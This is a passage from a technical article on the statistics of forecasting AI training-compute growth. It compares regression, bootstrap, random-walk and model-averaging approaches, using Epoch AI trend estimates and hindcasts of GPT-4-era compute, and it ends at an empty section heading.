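One way to get an interval is from the standard error of a regression slope. The forecaster fits the straight line that minimises the squared errors in log compute, then measures σ, the typical scatter of the models around that line. The standard error of the slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the release date of model i and t̄ is the average date. More scatter makes the slope less certain, while more models or a wider spread of dates make it more certain. With plenty of data, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the slope. Raising 10 to the power of each end turns the interval back into yearly growth factors.

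In the invented series of six values, the slope is 0.626 and the scatter is 0.198. The squared distances from the average date add up to 17.5, so the standard error is 0.198 / √17.5, or 0.0473. With so few points, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.645 to 2.13, and the interval runs from 3.35× to 5.33× a year. The same six values gave a standard error of 0.12 under the random walk, so the uncertainty of a growth rate also depends on the growth model.

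Epoch AI applied the regression method to 428 notable models released since 2010. It found growth of 4.7× a year with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although its headline figure for the same trend is 4.4×.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. A computer draws 100 models at random from a list of 100, returning each to the list before the next draw. Some models appear in the new list two or three times, and over a third don't appear at all. The computer fits the growth model to the new list, records the slope, and repeats the process several hundred times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded slopes bound a 90% interval.

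Epoch AI used 1,000 resamples for its May 2024 study. A separate Epoch AI analysis of what drives compute growth used 500 and found growth of 4.17× a year, with a range of 3.74× to 4.62×. That range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it covers only 80% of the resamples. A 90% interval would be wider, roughly 3.6× to 4.8×.

The bootstrap doesn't require normally distributed errors, and it can allow for uncertainty about the date of a break. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2× a year after 2018 has an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×, which reflects break dates from late 2016 to mid-2019. But the method can produce extremely wide intervals when some resamples leave few data to fit. When Epoch AI allowed a change of slope in the trend for all notable models, the interval for the latest growth rate ran from 3.9× to about 107,000× a year. In some resamples the best-fitting break came as late as October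 2023, so a few months of releases determined the slope after it.

### More records than evidence

Both methods assume that each model is separate evidence about the trend, which is false for many models. At the end of October 2022, the four largest models in Epoch AI's table were Google's PaLM and three versions of it with a little extra training (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM). Their compute figures lie between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and nearly all of that compute comes from PaLM's original training run. If Epoch AI misjudged that run, all four records are wrong in the same direction. Models with no common ancestor can also deviate from the trend together, because a handful of developers train most of the largest models, buy similar chips and face the same shortages.

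A standard correction works out how many independent models the data are worth. If n models come in groups of k released around the same time, and deviations from the trend within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 428 notable models come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. They then carry as much information as 116 independent models, and the interval widens from 4.3×–5.2× to about 3.9×–5.7×. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for this correlation because it draws related models, such as PaLM and Flan-PaLM, separately. Drawing whole families of models would be better, though there may not be enough families at the frontier for this to work well.

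Correlation over time probably matters more. Under a random walk, a shock in one year affects every later model, so a hundred releases in the same year still measure only that year's level. Fourteen years of data contain fourteen yearly steps, however many models they include. With yearly noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the drift is 0.3 / √14, or about 0.08. A 90% interval around Epoch AI's frontier growth rate of 5.3× per year would then run from 3.9× to 7.2×, compared with 4.9× to 5.7× from Epoch AI's bootstrap.

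Using only frontier models released before June 2020, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 6.9× a year, with an interval of 5.9× to 8.0×. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 5.9× a year gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, about twice the estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month and was then the largest model. Extrapolating at 8.0× gives about five times that estimate. A slowdown around 2018 could explain the error, but so could chance. The forecast at the central rate was 0.52 orders of magnitude too high, and random yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude would produce a standard deviation of 0.50 over the same period. The interval for the growth rate leaves out those shocks, so it is too narrow to use for future compute.

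### The variance of a forecast with an estimated drift

Farmer and Lafond derive a formula that combines future shocks with error in the drift. Let s² be the variance of the yearly noise, m the number of yearly steps in the data, and h the number of years ahead. Under a random walk, future log compute is

y(T + h) = y(T) + μh + the sum of h new shocks

The forecaster doesn't know the drift μ and uses an estimate m̂, the average of the m past steps. The forecast is y(T) + m̂h, so its error is

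h(μ − m̂) + the sum of h new shocks

The average of m independent steps has variance s²/m. Multiplying the drift error by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives s²h²/m. The h new shocks have a combined variance of s²h. Because the estimate depends only on past shocks, the two parts are independent and their variances add:

forecast variance = s²(h + h²/m)

Parameter error contributes h²/m of the total h + h²/m, or a share of h/(m + h). It contributes as much as process noise when the horizon is as long as the record. The table compares a 14-year record with the six-year record that a forecaster in 2024 would have had after a break in 2018, assuming yearly noise of 0.3.

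| Years ahead | Standard deviation, drift known | Standard deviation, 14 years of data | Share from parameter error | Standard deviation, 6 years of data | Share from parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 7% | 0.32 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 18% | 0.64 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 26% | 0.91 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 42% | 1.55 | 63% |

These are shares of the variance, so the effect on the interval's width is smaller. For a five-year forecast from six years of data, estimating the drift widens the interval by 35%.

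The forecaster must also estimate the noise from the same few steps, and the estimate may be far too low. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Relative to the estimated noise, the expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.18 with 14 steps and 1.67 with six. If a forecaster estimates noise of 0.3 from six steps, the 90% interval for compute five years ahead extends a factor of 68 either side of the median, compared with a factor of 13 if the drift and the noise were known.

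The average yearly step is the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. This is why the random walk was so sensitive to an error in the last value of the invented series. With six years of data, overestimating the latest model's compute by a factor of two raises a five-year forecast by a factor of 3.6.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) traces the basic formula to Sampson (1991) and Clements and Hendry (2001). Sampson also showed that a term in h² appears when the forecaster fits a trend line instead of a random walk. With one value a year over 14 years, parameter error makes up 37% of the variance of a five-year forecast from a trend line. The forecast's total standard deviation is still only about half that of the random walk, because noise around the line doesn't accumulate.

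### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data from before a past date and then checked against what followed. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They used the full records to make that selection, so a forecaster at the time could not have made it.

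For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and noise from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated noise for that technology so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as transistors and beer.

The data windows overlap, so the forecast errors are correlated and ordinary significance tests don't apply. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated many data sets with the same number and length of records, repeated the hindcasts on each, and compared the simulated errors with the real ones.

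The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to h + h²/m, much as the formula predicts. But the basic random walk predicted mean squared errors about half as large as the real ones, a gap far outside the range of the simulations. A version with correlated shocks, in which 63% of each shock is repeated the following year, matched the errors well across all 20 horizons.

Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% to match the errors, so part of the agreement is built in. The average across individual technologies was about 25%, a value they rejected using simulations. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The extra correlation may compensate for something else, such as drifts that change over time. Either way, a forecaster who assumes independent shocks is likely to be overconfident. If shocks to compute were correlated this strongly, the standard deviation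 of a five-year forecast from six years of data would rise from 0.91 to 1.17.

Lafond and colleagues ran similar tests on 51 products and technologies using experience curves, in which costs fall by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production doubles. With correlated shocks included, the predicted errors again matched the real ones reasonably well. They assumed that future production was known, but a real forecaster would have to predict that too. When production grows at a constant rate, their formula for the variance matches the one for the random walk.

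Both tests concern costs, and the formula may do worse for compute. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth. Training compute may behave more like production in this respect, because developers decide how much to buy.

### The price of a short record

When Epoch AI updated its compute trends in May 2024, it estimated that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4× a year since its previous update in February 2022, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. For the whole period from 2010, the estimate was 4.1× a year, with an interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. On the log scale, the interval for the short period is more than nine times as wide, mostly because the range of dates is about a sixth as long. The rest of the difference comes mainly from having fewer models.

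Over five years, growth of 1.5× a year multiplies compute by 8, and growth of 11.8× multiplies it by about 230,000. Epoch AI took the 4.4× estimate as a sign that the earlier trend had held, but noted that the interval was wide. The agreement is weak evidence because the interval is also consistent with growth at half or twice the earlier rate. A trend through OpenAI's five flagship GPT models was even less certain, at 10.9× a year with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×.

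Epoch AI's newest published growth rate for frontier language models is 5× a year since 2020, with an interval of 4× to 6×. On the log scale, this interval is about a fifth as wide as the one for 2022 to 2024, but five years of growth at 6× a year still yields 7.6 times as much compute as five years at 4×. If compute follows a random walk with yearly noise of 0.3, six years of data support an interval no narrower than about 3× to 8×, even when the noise is known.

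### When older data mislead

A longer record reduces parameter error by an amount that depends on the growth model. If developers release the same number of models each year, doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error of a fitted line's slope by a factor of 2.8, because it doubles both the number of models and the range of dates. It cuts the standard error of a random walk's drift by a factor of only 1.4. Process noise stays the same in both cases. Adding more models from the same years mainly averages out measurement error and differences between developers.

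The formula assumes that the drift has been constant throughout the record. If it has, a forecaster should use all the data. Farmer and Lafond tested this assumption by varying the number of past changes used for each forecast from 4 to 16. Errors fell as the window grew, about as fast as they would with a constant drift. Extending the window to 35 changed little, although only five technologies had records that long.

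The growth rate of training compute clearly changed around 2010 and may have changed again around 2018. Epoch AI's estimate for 2010 to 2024, 5.3× a year, has a narrower interval than its estimate of 4.2× a year since 2018. If growth did slow in 2018, a five-year forecast based on the more precise estimate would overstate compute by a factor of 3.2.

Dropping the older data removes this bias but increases parameter error. Under a random walk with k years of data after a break and j years before it, keeping the older years gives the smaller expected squared error as long as the change in drift is less than

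s√(1/k + 1/j)

With yearly noise of 0.3, eight years before the break and six after it, this threshold is 0.16 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's estimates of 6.9× before June 2020 and 4.2× after 2018 differ by 0.22, which is above the threshold and slightly favours the short record, though the periods overlap. If the noise were 0.47, the value extrapolated from technology costs, the threshold would be 0.25 and the long record would be better. Six yearly steps are too few to show which record is better, since an estimated noise of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6.

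A forecaster could instead fit the break explicitly, but this adds parameters. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier work in which fitting more than one parameter to short records often made forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond mention another option, a weighted average that gives older years gradually less influence. It doesn't require a date for the break, but the forecaster still has to choose how quickly the weights decline.

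## How the growth models are tested against each other

Forecasters can check whether the data support a break around 2018 before fitting one. The most thorough check for training compute is Epoch AI's May 2024 study, which fitted four curves to the same data: a straight line on the log scale, a kinked line, a line with a jump in level, and a hyperbola. The study compared how well each curve fitted the data and predicted held-out models, and how often it ranked first when the data were resampled. The best curve sometimes depends on the measure used, and none of these measures tests how well a curve forecasts.

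### Paying for extra parameters

A kinked line never fits worse than a straight one, because a straight line is just a kinked line with the same slope on both sides. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. If errors are independent and normal, −2 ln L equals n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. With 100 data points, each extra parameter adds 4.6 points to the score, so it lowers the score overall only if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 4.5%. Lohn treats a difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. That scale assumes the data points are independent, which is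 not true of AI models that share a parent or were affected by the same chip shortage.

The likelihood-ratio test uses the same likelihoods without the penalty. Its statistic is

D = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀)

where L₁ belongs to the larger model and L₀ to the simpler one. If the simpler model is true and the sample is large, D follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the observed one. The test applies only when the simpler model is a special case of the larger one, so it can compare a straight line with a kinked line but not with most other growth models.

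The two methods gave conflicting results for Epoch AI's 333 notable models. In likelihood-ratio tests against the straight line, the kinked line had a p-value of 0.011 and the line with a jump had a p-value of 0.008, both below the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the straight line. But the straight line had the better BIC, by 6.2 points over the kinked line and 9.5 over the line with a jump.

The p-values are too small because the standard test assumes a break date fixed in advance, whereas Epoch AI searched for the date. It chose the one with the lowest BIC among those that left at least ten models on each side. In a textbook case with one changing coefficient, D must exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level if the date is known, and about 8.7 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series for the best date.

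Searching for the break date also weakens BIC's penalty. Epoch AI seems to have counted the date as a parameter, since a single extra parameter would have added only ln 333, or 5.8 points, and the kinked line lost by more than that. But the usual derivation of BIC assumes that the fit changes smoothly with every parameter. When a line can jump, moving the break past one more AI model changes the fit abruptly, so the standard penalty for the date is probably too low.

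### Held-out models and resampled data

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k groups, fits the curve to all but one, and measures the curve's errors on the group left out. The analyst repeats this for each group and averages the squared errors. The method needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that follows noise in the training data will tend to miss the held-out points.

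Epoch AI compared the growth models using cross-validation with ten groups. For notable AI models, the mean squared error was 3.27 for both the straight line and the kinked line, 3.28 for the line with a jump, and 3.24 for the hyperbola. All four have a typical error of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 60, so cross-validation gives little reason to choose one over another.

Random cross-validation does not test forecasting. If the groups are random, the curve that predicts a 2017 model's compute has been fitted to models from 2016 and 2018. Flan-PaLM may be in the held-out group while PaLM, which accounts for nearly all its compute, is in the data used to fit the curve. A curve can do well on this test and still forecast badly a year after the data end. Testing forecasts requires hindcasts from several cutoff dates, and fourteen years of data allow only one or two separate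 five-year tests.

The third measure was the bootstrap preference rate, the share of 1,000 resampled datasets in which a curve had a lower BIC than the straight line. For notable models, the rate was 42% for the kinked line, 46% for the line with a jump and 24% for the hyperbola. These percentages show how much the result depends on which models are in the dataset. They are not probabilities that a curve is right, because every resample is drawn from the same historical data.

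Resampling also favours flexible curves. A model that appears three times in a resample counts as three independent observations, so a curve that bends towards it gains three times as much. On the actual data, the line with a jump lost to the straight line by 9.5 points, but in at least nine resamples out of ten it either lost by less than 9.0 or won. (Epoch AI's appendix calls its intervals 80% in the text and 90% in the tables.)

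Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than a simple exponential for notable models, though it could not rule out an acceleration.

### The break at the frontier

The results for the running top ten look much clearer. The table shows them with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The BIC column gives each curve's score minus the straight line's, so a negative number is evidence for the curve.

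| Data | Curve | BIC difference | Resamples preferring it | Cross-validation error | Latest yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo systems | Straight line | 0 | n/a | 0.74 | 5.3× |
| | Kinked line | −37.9 | 100% | 0.63 | 3.3× |
| | Line with a jump | −44.2 | 100% | 0.60 | 4.4× |
| | Hyperbola | +36.7 | 0% | 1.02 | n/a |
| Without AlphaGo systems | Straight line | 0 | n/a | 0.53 | 5.3× |
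| | Kinked line | −20.9 | 100% | 0.51 | 4.2× |
| | Line with a jump | −19.2 | 100% | 0.54 | 4.8× |
| | Hyperbola | +39.1 | 0% | 0.76 | n/a |

Hyperbolic growth does worse on every measure in both datasets. A model with a break in the trend beats the straight line in every resample. Taken at face value, the BIC difference of 38 between them gives odds of more than a hundred million to one in favor of the break.

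The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the two AlphaGo systems, which date from 2017, just before the kinked line's best break date of January 2018. Because the two halves of a kinked line must meet, the high values in 2017 raise the meeting point, which makes the earlier slope steeper and the later one shallower. Removing the two systems raises the kinked line's latest growth rate from 3.3× to 4.2× a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about three over five years. The line with a jump can drop back after 2017, so its latest growth rate changes less, from 4.4× to 4.8×.

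Epoch AI excluded the two systems because they relied heavily on simulated games. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if Epoch AI had chosen it before seeing how much the two systems affected the trend. The distinction between these systems and language models has also become less clear, because developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo.

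Without the AlphaGo systems, cross-validation gives little support for a break. The kinked line's typical error is 0.71 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.73 for the straight line, and the line with a jump does slightly worse than the straight line. A similar conflict appears in Epoch AI's analysis of Google DeepMind's largest models. The two lines with breaks beat the straight line by 26 and 34 points on BIC, and both beat it in every resample, but their cross-validation errors were higher. Epoch AI kept the straight line there. By the same rule, it would have rejected a jump at the frontier and only narrowly accepted the kink.

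Epoch AI also found the break at every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The line with a jump scored best in every resample at each cut-off, by 38 to 53 points. But the top 20 contains the top 5, so these sixteen results are largely the same result repeated. Judging by the scores, these runs seem to have included the AlphaGo systems.

### Could chance have produced the break?

All four of Epoch AI's curves assume that models scatter independently around the trend. Suppose instead that the top-ten series contains 100 models in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, as in the earlier illustration. They would count as 27 independent models. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked line improves the fit by about 30 points before BIC's penalty and has a net advantage of 21 points after it. With the smaller effective sample, the improvement shrinks to about 8 points and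 the penalty is 6.6, which leaves a net advantage of about 1.5 points.

The evidence for a kink would be weaker still if shocks to compute were permanent. If compute followed a random walk with constant drift and yearly noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, average growth in the eight years before 2018 would still differ by chance from average growth in the six years after. Nearly one time in five, the difference would be at least as large as the gap between Epoch AI's frontier estimates of 6.9× a year before June 2020 and 4.2× a year after 2018. Choosing the break date that gives the largest difference would make gaps of this size more common. Epoch AI's p-value for the kink, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, rests on the assumption that shocks are not permanent.

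Econometricians use unit-root tests to check for permanent shocks. A common version, the Dickey–Fuller test, fits

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + bt + γy(t−1) + e(t)

where y is log compute, a and b describe a trend, and e is noise. If γ is zero, shocks are permanent and compute follows a random walk. If γ is −1, deviations from the trend vanish the following year. The test starts from the assumption that γ is zero, so it favours a random walk unless the data show a clear pull back towards the trend.

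A short series seldom reveals a tendency to return to trend. If half of each deviation from the trend disappeared every year, a test of the random walk on 14 yearly values would typically give a statistic between −2 and −3. Rejecting the random walk at the 5% level requires a statistic below about −3.8, so the test would usually fail to reject it even though it was false. An unmodelled break makes this error more likely, because a trend line with one real change of slope can look like a random walk. Some tests start from the opposite assumption, that compute returns to a trend, and they often fail to reject that too on so short a record.

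A Bayesian comparison can set a random walk directly against a trend with a break. It uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over all the parameter values that a model allows:

m = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here y is the data, θ is the set of parameters, and p(θ) is the prior, or how plausible each parameter value was before anyone saw the data. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the factor by which the data should change the odds between them. BIC is a large-sample approximation to −2 ln m. The marginal likelihood is also the product of the densities the model gives to each new value using only the earlier ones, so models with a record of good short-range forecasts score higher.

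The disadvantage is that the result depends on the prior. Making the prior for the change in slope ten times wider can reduce the evidence for a break by a factor of ten while hardly changing the fitted line. A long series can outweigh that factor, but a dozen or so yearly values may not.

*Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling* (Chan and Zhang, 2026) gives a fast approximation to the marginal likelihood for models with hidden quantities that change over time, such as a drifting growth rate. In simulations, the method identified the true model for 149 of 150 series. But the smallest series in the paper's accuracy tests has 500 observations, and one application uses 19,266 stock returns. When Chan and Zhang refitted seven models to those returns at the end of each month, the ranking changed during the year. The approximation was unreliable in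 three of the 77 fits, each time because of the variance of rare jumps. A jump model for compute would have the same difficulty, and there would be far less data to fit it to.

### What earlier trend studies predicted

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez fitted a trend to 15 systems and found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5× a year. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and they said past trends could not show how long it would last.

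The 3.4-month doubling trend stopped almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to March 2023 overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of more than 5,000.

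Readers of the post disagreed about one of its data points, the training compute of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar. Lyzhov had estimated 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which one reader corrected down to 6 × 10²². An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 40, enough to change whether growth appeared to have stalled. As late as January 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute* described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less uninterrupted.

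*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, published a month later, largely reproduced OpenAI's result for the period OpenAI had studied. Training compute across 31 systems doubled every 3.7 months between September 2012 and December 2017. When the paper extended the period to February 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. The faster estimate came from a short period that ended with an exceptional group of systems.

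The paper's preferred explanation was two concurrent trends. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months for most models, but every 9.9 months (95% interval: 7.7 to 17.1 months) for 16 large-scale models, beginning with AlphaGo. The researchers separated the groups by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the split, and said they were not confident in the distinction. They suggested several possible causes for the large-scale models' slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and limited budgets. A chip shortage might delay growth for a year or two, while a budget limit could lower the growth rate for much longer.

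The paper estimated that training compute across all models grew 4.4× a year from 2010 to 2022. This is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 4.1×, which used more than three times as many models. The paper's slow trend for large-scale models, which doubles every 9.9 months, underpredicted later growth. Extended from GPT-3, it gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2023, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

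Lohn then compared a straight line with a kinked one for models near the record. The kinked line had the better BIC, by 32 points. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score with a smaller penalty for extra parameters, he estimated a one-in-fifty-million chance that the straight line was better. He was right that developers could not keep up the growth rate of the 2010s, though his explanation for the slowdown has held up less well. His analysis and both of Epoch AI's use versions of the same database and assume independent errors, so their agreement about a slowdown is weaker evidence than it appears.

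### Forecasting from before GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could account for the largest models of 2023. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× to 5× a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, whose training compute is estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same growth gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra, which is estimated to have used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The match is close, but Epoch AI had derived the rates from data that included both models, so this was not a forecast.

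For a true hindcast, Epoch AI refitted its trends to models released before June 2020. Training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models (2.7× to 3.8×) and 6.9× a year for frontier models (5.9× to 8.0×). Both rates were defensible, because the notable models gave a larger sample that depended less on a few record-breaking runs, while the frontier models were closer to what the forecaster wanted to predict.

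| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× a year | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9× a year | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The estimates for both models fall between the two forecasts, which differ by a factor of 15 by December 2023. Epoch AI's description of the projection as "reasonably consistent" with what happened is fair for the range as a whole, but GPT-4's estimated compute implies growth of about 4.5× a year from GPT-3, which is outside both intervals. Each interval covered error in the growth rate for one set of models, but the choice of set mattered more than that error.

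A probabilistic forecast needs a score that takes its width into account. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome in the same units as the forecast, and lower is better. For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

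Suppose two forecasters in 2020 both used a growth rate of 6.9× a year to predict GPT-4's compute. The first allowed only for the published interval on that rate, which gives a standard deviation of 0.11 orders of magnitude. The second also allowed for yearly shocks of 0.3, which raises it to 0.51. Their median forecasts were equally wrong, but the second forecast gave the actual outcome about 7,000 times as much probability density. It also had the better CRPS, 0.32 against 0.46. The log score, which depends only on that density, penalises overconfidence so severely that a bad estimate of a single model's compute can decide a comparison. CRPS is less sensitive to such errors, but it also penalises forecasters less for treating a real outcome as nearly impossible.

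A third forecaster who used 3.2× a year and allowed for the same shocks would have given the outcome only about 1.2 times as much probability density as the second did. So a single hindcast, scored with realistic noise, hardly distinguishes growth of 3.2× a year from growth of 6.9×. Adding Gemini Ultra helps little, because it came out nine months after GPT-4 and shares most of the same history. Training compute has only one history, so forecasters can't pool thousands of hindcasts as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies.

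### Newer data and a possible test

The May 2024 comparison of four curves seems to be the latest. Later estimates mostly come from fitting a single trend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted one to frontier models and found growth of 4.8× a year, close to Epoch AI's latest figure of 5×. Both figures agree with the 2024 estimates, but fitting a single trend doesn't test whether another growth model would fit better.

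Growth rates estimated from short windows can vary widely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compared the median training compute of notable models in successive years. It found growth of 48× from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35× from 2024 to 2025, and used the second figure as its estimate of yearly growth. The same medians imply growth of 8× a year from 2023 to 2025. Each year's median depends on which models developers disclose, so neither yearly figure is a good guide to growth at the frontier.

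*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tested its projection by counting models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It calculated that there should have been 23 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data contained 24. But the calculation took the size of the largest 2024 model as given, so the close match mainly checks how the projection distributes models below that model.

One simple test compares the earlier growth rates with the largest known runs since May 2024, but the result depends on when the test ends. Growth since Gemini Ultra averaged about 6× a year up to xAI's release of Grok-3 in February 2025, and about 4× up to the release of Grok 4 that July. By July 2026, with Grok 4 still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, the average had fallen to 2.4×. The 6× rate is close to the frontier trend from before GPT-3, while 2.4× is close to the slow large-scale trend of 2022. Undisclosed runs may account for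 much of the decline.

GPT-5 may provide a better test of whether shocks are permanent. Epoch AI's article on the model said that training compute had fallen behind its trend but would probably return to it, perhaps only briefly, because developers had continued to build data centres. A return to the trend in the next flagship models would favour a trend with independent noise, while growth at the old rate from the lower level would favour a random walk. Outsiders can distinguish between these outcomes only if they can estimate how much compute those models used.

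## How much of the forecast spread comes from model choice

Forecasters usually choose one growth model and report only the error in its parameters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, fits a single exponential to 47 frontier models released between 2010 and 2024. It finds a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5, or growth of 4.5× to 5.1× a year. Over four and a half years, forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 1.7. For its top-ten models, Epoch AI fitted a straight line, a kinked line and a line with a jump. Over the same period, forecasts from those three lines differ by a factor of nearly eight.

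### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the two sources of spread:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

Y is the base-10 logarithm of compute at some future date and M is the growth model. The first term is the variance that remains within each model, averaged over the models. The second is the variance between the models' mean forecasts. If model j has weight wⱼ, mean forecast fⱼ and variance vⱼ, and the weights add up to one, then

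total variance = Σ wⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼ(fⱼ − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the forecasts. The share due to model choice is the second sum divided by the total.

For year 8 of the invented six-value series, the random walk predicted 27.8 with a variance of 0.36, and the fitted line predicted 28.12 with a variance of 0.11, both including process noise. With equal weights, the average variance within the models is 0.237 and the variance between their forecasts is 0.026. Model choice therefore contributes 10% of the total variance, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of two, because each model is so uncertain.

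In *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, Dustin and Clarke (2024) apply the law a second time inside each model, which splits the first term into process noise and parameter error, so the total has three parts. The term for model choice is zero when one model has all the weight or when all the models with any weight make the same mean forecast.

### Model averaging and the price of oil

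Using the law requires a weight for each model. Model averaging uses the same weights to combine the candidates into one forecast:

p(y | data) = Σ wⱼ pⱼ(y | data)

Here pⱼ is the whole forecast distribution under model j, so the result is a mixture of distributions, not an average of central forecasts. If two models give very different forecasts, the mixture can have two peaks, with little probability near the mean between them.

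In the Bayesian version, a model's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its marginal likelihood. Using BIC to approximate the marginal likelihood makes the weight proportional to

p(Mⱼ) × exp(−BICⱼ / 2)

where p(Mⱼ) is the prior probability. With equal priors, a lead of 2 points gives odds of 2.7 to one and a lead of 10 points gives odds of 148 to one. Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, trusts BIC only to produce a shortlist of models and then calculates the weights with a closer approximation. He also found that models with the wrong error distribution could still identify the right variables while giving different weights. Epoch AI's BIC scores assume normal, independent errors, so their ranking of the curves is probably more reliable than the weights they imply.

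Much of the case for model averaging comes from Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). Draper objects that analysts search the data for the best model and then calculate intervals as if they had known in advance that it was correct. He cites a simulation study by Adams of 114 ways to build a regression from data that contained no real relationship. A valid test would have given an average p-value of 0.5, but the most opportunistic strategy gave an average well below 0.001.

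Draper's main forecasting example is the price of oil. In 1980, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. The group's report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Weighting the ten models equally under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. By then, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

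The disagreement between the ten models was visible in the report. But the limits left out the other eleven scenarios, one of which resembled what happened, and the error that each model would have made even with the right inputs. Draper's full calculation, as Dustin and Clarke report it, gives

178 + 363 + 354 = 895

for the variance within models, between models and between scenarios. The total corresponds to a standard deviation of about $30, while the limits of $27 and $51 imply one of about $7. About 80% of the variance came from the choice of model and scenario. Dustin and Clarke could not check these figures, because they had neither the data nor the details of the models.

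Some compute projections report these sources of error separately. Epoch AI projects the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP under a conservative, a median and an aggressive scenario. Each scenario's 80% interval covers only uncertainty about inputs that the scenarios share, such as hardware price-performance and the length of training runs. This is clearer than the oil report, but a reader can't combine the three intervals into one without weights for the scenarios.

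*On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025), a study of reading and mathematics targets in schools, makes the same argument for averaging models and cites research in which averaging predicted better than any single model. The theoretical guarantee behind such results assumes that one of the candidate models is true and that their prior probabilities are right, and neither assumption is certain for training compute.

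### Three curves carried to 2030

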